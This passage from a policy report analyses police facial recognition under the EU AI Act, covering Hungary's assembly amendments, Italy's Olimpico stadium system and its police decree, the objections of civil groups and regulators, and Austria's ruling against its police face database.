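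Earlier that month, six organisations, including HCLU and Háttér Society, had asked the government to repeal Section 13/A and the related petty offence rules. They also wanted parliament to restore the facial recognition law to its earlier wording, and then hold a public consultation on how serious an offence should be to justify its use, according to hvg.hu's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). This was much less than the complete ban that Reclaim Your Face wanted, since the earlier wording already allowed facial recognition for petty offences punishable by imprisonment.

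On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The new wording protects minors from material that can "seriously impair" their development and no longer singles out sexual and gender diversity. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had called the government's reform an important step but said more remained to be done.

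The 2025 amendments on assembly and facial recognition were in force in June 2026, but it is unclear whether they still are. No report confirms that parliament has since repealed them, and Benics (2026), in *Elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt*, describes the October vote without mentioning either amendment. If parliament changed only the 2021 law, Section 13/A would remain in force but prohibit much less, because the restriction it refers to no longer mentions homosexuality. The facial recognition amendment does not depend on that restriction, so police could still use facial recognition to search for anyone suspected of a petty offence, at Pride or any other demonstration.

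## National police laws and the authorities that check them

Italy now has the kind of national law that the Act requires before police can use live identification. Part of it appears to stem from a facial recognition system at Rome's Olimpico football stadium that ran for four years without an adequate legal basis.

### The cameras at the Olimpico

In 2016 Italy's data protection authority approved a system for the stadium that linked pictures taken at the gates to the name on each ticket. If fans fought during a match, police could compare those pictures with footage from inside. In 2021 Sport e Salute, the state-controlled company that manages the stadium, had a different system installed.

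In *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium*, Rijtano (2026) used the authority's inspection reports to show how the newer system worked. Cameras took seven photos of each person who entered. The system kept these for seven days with the person's name, date and place of birth, and seat. If someone committed a crime, an operator could upload a picture of the suspect and see the closest matches from the crowd.

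The inspection reports do not establish when the software turned the photos into biometric templates. If it did so at the gates, the police held a temporary biometric database of every spectator. An anonymous source told Rijtano that the 2016 system made no templates of the whole crowd in advance, but that the 2021 system may have. It is also unclear whether the newer system could work live. A public document from 2021 described it as "real-time", but a Sport e Salute representative told inspectors that the version in use was not real-time.

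The authority first inspected the system in August 2024, three years after it was installed. When inspectors returned in January 2025, it was still running and held pictures of everyone who had attended two Lazio matches that week. In March the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate that the technology complied with privacy rules. On 28 May the authority told his ministry by email that the cameras had operated "in the continued absence of an adequate legal basis", and asked it to suspend them before the authority had to take formal measures. The ministry suspended them the next day.

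The AI Act's bans had applied for almost four months by then, but the authority based its objection on data protection law instead. In September 2026 it was still investigating whether to impose sanctions. The ministry has refused to disclose how often police used the system to identify people.

### What the draft decree allowed

In September 2025 Italy adopted a general law on AI that left the rules for police to a government decree. The cabinet backed a draft on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament for an opinion two weeks later. The draft, Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), covers retrospective identification in Article 10 and live identification in Article 8 and a new Article 359-ter of the Code of Criminal Procedure.

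| | Article 8 (live) | Article 359-ter (live) | Article 10 (retrospective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing threats; finding missing people and certain victims | Finding suspects and fugitives for Annex II crimes; finding victims in a criminal case | Identifying a suspect after any crime |
| Who asks | Senior police officers | The prosecutor | Nobody; the officer in charge decides |
| Who authorises | The district prosecutor | A judge | Nobody |
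| Time limit | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable | Data kept for 7 days |

Under Article 8, the prosecutor receives applications from provincial police chiefs, provincial commanders of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza (Italy's other two main police forces), and heads of central police services. The application must state the purpose, duration, area, databases and technology, and the people sought. These people must be "identifiable" in relation to the threat or the search, but police don't need to know their names. This is close to the test in the Commission's guidelines.

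In an emergency, police can start once they have told the prosecutor, even by phone. They must send the request within 24 hours of starting, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide. The Act allows this kind of emergency start. The fifteen-day periods are more worrying, because the draft doesn't limit how many times they can be renewed. A prosecutor who kept finding that the threat persisted could keep the cameras running for months.

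It is debatable whether a prosecutor is independent enough to give the authorisation the Act requires. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, which helps the government's case. But in a 2021 ruling on access to Estonian phone records, the EU Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs investigations is not independent enough to authorise access to such data. The ruling does not settle the matter, because it interpreted a different law and Article 8 concerns prevention, but it gives campaigners a good argument for requiring a judge's authorisation instead.

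The draft also loosens the reporting rules. Police must notify the data protection authority after using live identification, but the prosecutor or judge can delay the notice for three months, and then for three more. Police can also report several similar uses together. The Act requires notice of each use, so a single notice would at least have to list every use separately.

### Seven days of faces

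Article 10 let police add facial recognition to lawful CCTV systems wherever "public order and security" required it. The system would automatically process the biometric data of everyone entering such a place or event and store it for seven days, along with their names and any seat number from the scanned tickets. After a crime, police could compare a suspect's face with the stored data. This is almost identical to the Olimpico system, and a source told Rijtano that the government wrote the decree to fill the legal gap there. Stadium managers and event organisers could install the cameras at their own expense and lend them to the police free of charge.

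The draft would not require a judge or prosecutor to approve the comparison. It relies on the exception for first identifications in Article 26(10) of the Act, which does not apply until December 2027.

The draft required enough time between recording and comparison to avoid live identification, but did not say how much. If a fan throws a flare in the twentieth minute of a match and police search for his face at half-time, he is almost certainly still in the stadium, and under the Commission's guidelines the search is probably live. Throwing a flare is unlikely to be an Annex II offence, so the Act would forbid a live search. If police wait until the crowd has gone home, the search is retrospective and Article 10 allows it. An officer under pressure to find the fan before he leaves would have a strong reason to search too early.

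### What the Italian partners asked for

The Italian Network for Digital Human Rights (Rete Diritti Umani Digitali) is a coalition of ten groups, including two Reclaim Your Face partners, Hermes Center and Privacy Network, along with Amnesty International Italy and the prisoners' rights group Antigone. Earlier in 2026, the Network had helped extend Italy's moratorium on facial recognition in public places to 31 December 2027. It called its own work fundamental to that result (Rete Diritti Umani Digitali, 2026). The government still drafted the police decree a few months later, despite the moratorium.

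The Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali wants a total ban on biometric recognition, both live and retrospective. In its submission to parliament, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell’ambito del parere sull’A.G. n. 418*, it asked for Articles 8 and 10 to be deleted, but added fallback demands in case parliament would not go that far.

The Network's fallback proposal on Article 10 was to exempt public demonstrations. The Network argued that seven days was too long to keep biometric data on people with no connection to a crime. It also argued that the article broke the AI Act's ban on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of CCTV footage.

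The scraping argument is better than it may first appear. The draft defines untargeted scraping as the automated, indiscriminate, large-scale extraction and collection of faces from the internet or CCTV, using AI, to build a facial recognition database. That fairly describes how the cameras were to work under Article 10. The government could reply that a camera at a gate takes new pictures and does not scrape old ones, but the definition includes collecting faces from CCTV. Deleting the data after a week would not help the government much either, since the Commission's guidelines count temporary collections as databases.

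For Article 8, the Network's main fallback demands were:

- only a prosecutor should be able to request live identification, and a judge should authorise it;
- the oral emergency procedure should go;
- the law should cap the number of renewals;
- the government should explain what searching for someone "dynamically" means, since following a person from camera to camera is much more intrusive than a single match;
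- it should also explain how police could draw on other public bodies' databases.

The Network also objected that the draft left too much to the interior ministry. Together with the justice ministry, it would set the minimum accuracy of live systems by decree, which the Network thought would include the threshold at which two faces count as a match. A lower threshold helps police find more of the people they want, but it also produces more false matches. The interior ministry would also both write the detailed rules for the Article 10 database and be legally responsible for the data in it. The Network thought this might be unconstitutional, because Italian law requires parliament to set precise criteria when it delegates rules that affect fundamental rights.

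The draft required a fundamental rights impact assessment for live identification but only a data protection assessment for Article 10, although Article 10 would cover everyone entering a venue. The Network wanted both assessments for both uses. It also wanted the data protection authority to give parliament an annual report on error rates and the types of crime involved.

The Network's request to remove drug trafficking from the offences that justify live identification is harder to assess. The Act lets a state exclude that offence, and the Network feared that police could easily use a drug accusation as a pretext to follow activists or journalists. But it gave no examples, and Article 359-ter would at least require a judge to find sufficient evidence against the suspect.

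### The objections from the authority and Brussels

The data protection authority gave its opinion on 14 July. It backed the draft on certain conditions but agreed with the Network about the most important part of Article 10. Rijtano reports that the authority said automatically turning the faces of everyone present into biometric data "does not comply" with the AI Act. The authority also considered the definition of the places covered too broad.

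According to *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026), the government replied that collection and recognition were two distinct stages, and that biometric processing would take place only after a crime. This defence does not fit the June draft, under which the system would process biometric data when people enter. A database of face templates already contains biometric data, whether or not police search it. The defence would work better for a system that stored only ordinary photographs.

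Commenting on the dispute at the end of July, a Commission spokesperson restated the ban on live identification and said the Commission did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public spaces. The Italian press treated this as a warning, but it was fairly general, because the dispute was mostly about Article 10. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, announced an urgent question asking what the Commission would do about Italy.

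The Commission had been about as cautious over Hungary. But Hungary's parliament had already passed its law when the Commission first commented, whereas the Italian government could still change its draft.

### What changed before approval

The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August. The changes mainly concerned the collection of biometric data in public places, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). The system would still photograph everyone entering a venue and keep the pictures for seven days, but it would convert them into biometric data only after a crime. Rijtano takes this account from other Italian media reports, written before the official text was public.

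If the account is right, the government met the authority's main objection and part of the Network's. People who attend a match or march where no crime occurs would never enter a biometric database. A single crime, perhaps even one thrown bottle in a crowd of 50,000, could still put everyone there in the database, because the software must convert the stored photographs before it can find a suspect among them.

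It is less clear who authorises live identification. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported a double check by a prosecutor and a judge. But Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, which quotes parts of the approved Article 8, says the district prosecutor decides. Both accounts could be correct, since Article 359-ter, as it stood in June, already required the prosecutor to apply to a judge. If so, the double check was not new, and the Network did not win a requirement for a judge to approve preventive searches. Il Sole 24 Ore also mentions an extension of "a further fifteen days", which could mean one renewal or many.

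Police who use live identification without authorisation must delete the data, except for anything they lawfully obtained "on another legal basis". The authority also made it a condition that the law define this exception, but the government did not fully accept this condition. The August text only referred to Italy's general decree on police data, which leaves police room to argue that they may keep data they should have deleted. The disagreement reportedly helped to delay the new decree, and it is unclear whether the government settled the dispute before publication.

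The Network did not get either article deleted. It is unclear whether it won any of its smaller demands, such as the exemption for demonstrations or the annual report. It is also unclear how much it influenced the change to Article 10, because the authority had made the same objection and the governing parties Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia had spent a week quarrelling over the decree, as Vinciguerra (2026) recounts in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*.

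The decree came into force at the end of September, but that does not mean police have begun to use real-time facial recognition, although *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) describes a "deployment". The June draft left the technical requirements to later ministerial decrees and gave the interior ministry three months to write the one for Article 10. If the final text kept that deadline, the ministry has until the end of December 2026. The Olimpico system was still off in early September.

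### The Austrian police database

A complaint by epicenter.works, a Reclaim Your Face partner, established that Austria's police also lacked an adequate legal basis for facial recognition. In March 2023 police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and later compared his picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing. The man learned about the search only when he asked to see the data held on him. He contacted epicenter.works, which complained to the Austrian data protection authority on his behalf.

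Austria's data protection authority ruled that a police facial recognition search was unlawful, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, published in July 2026. The police had relied on Section 75 of the Security Police Act, a general provision that allows them to compare identification data. Lawmakers wrote it for fingerprint records, and it contains no explicit rules on facial recognition.

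The complaint made two arguments under the Law Enforcement Directive. The first was that Article 8 requires national law to specify the aims and purposes of the processing and the data involved. The EU Court of Justice has also required a clear and precise legal basis when police process sensitive data. A general power to compare records does not meet that standard.

The police said they had internal technical and organisational safeguards. epicenter.works's second argument was that the law itself must contain the safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. It cited Article 11 of the Directive, which covers automated decisions (the rule on biometric and other sensitive data is Article 10). The authority accepted both arguments.

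The AI Act would not have helped the man. The police photographed him more than a year before it became law, and its ban on live identification does not cover searches run afterwards, as this one was. Until Article 26(10) applies, the Directive is the main EU law that partners can use against retrospective identification. The Austrian decision also gives some support to EDRi's "de-facto banned" argument, but for a different reason, namely that Austria's existing law was not enough.

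epicenter.works concludes that every automated face match since 2020 that relied only on this law was unlawful. The authority was deciding one man's complaint, so it did not formally rule on the others. But the defect it found was in the law and had nothing to do with his particular circumstances, so the same reasoning should apply to them. Some searches have had much worse consequences than his. In another Austrian case, facial recognition software wrongly identified a man as the leader of a criminal organisation, and he spent two months in prison.

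The decision may not be final. The interior ministry could challenge it before the Federal Administrative Court. The government could also respond as Italy's did after the Olimpico case, by passing a law that supplies the missing legal basis. Such a law would have to contain explicit limits and safeguards, which would better protect people whom police now search under a fingerprint rule, but it would also make the practice much harder to challenge.

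### Denmark and Ireland

EDRi's strategy of blocking national authorising laws may not work in Denmark and Ireland, which have special positions under protocols to the EU treaties. According to the Act's recitals, the live identification ban, its procedure and Article 26(10) do not bind Denmark when its police process personal data. They also do not bind Ireland when the police work falls under EU cooperation rules that it has not joined.

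The AI Act would therefore not require Denmark to pass the kind of law that Italy needed before letting its police use live identification. Campaigners there would have to rely on national law, data protection rules and the European Convention on Human Rights.
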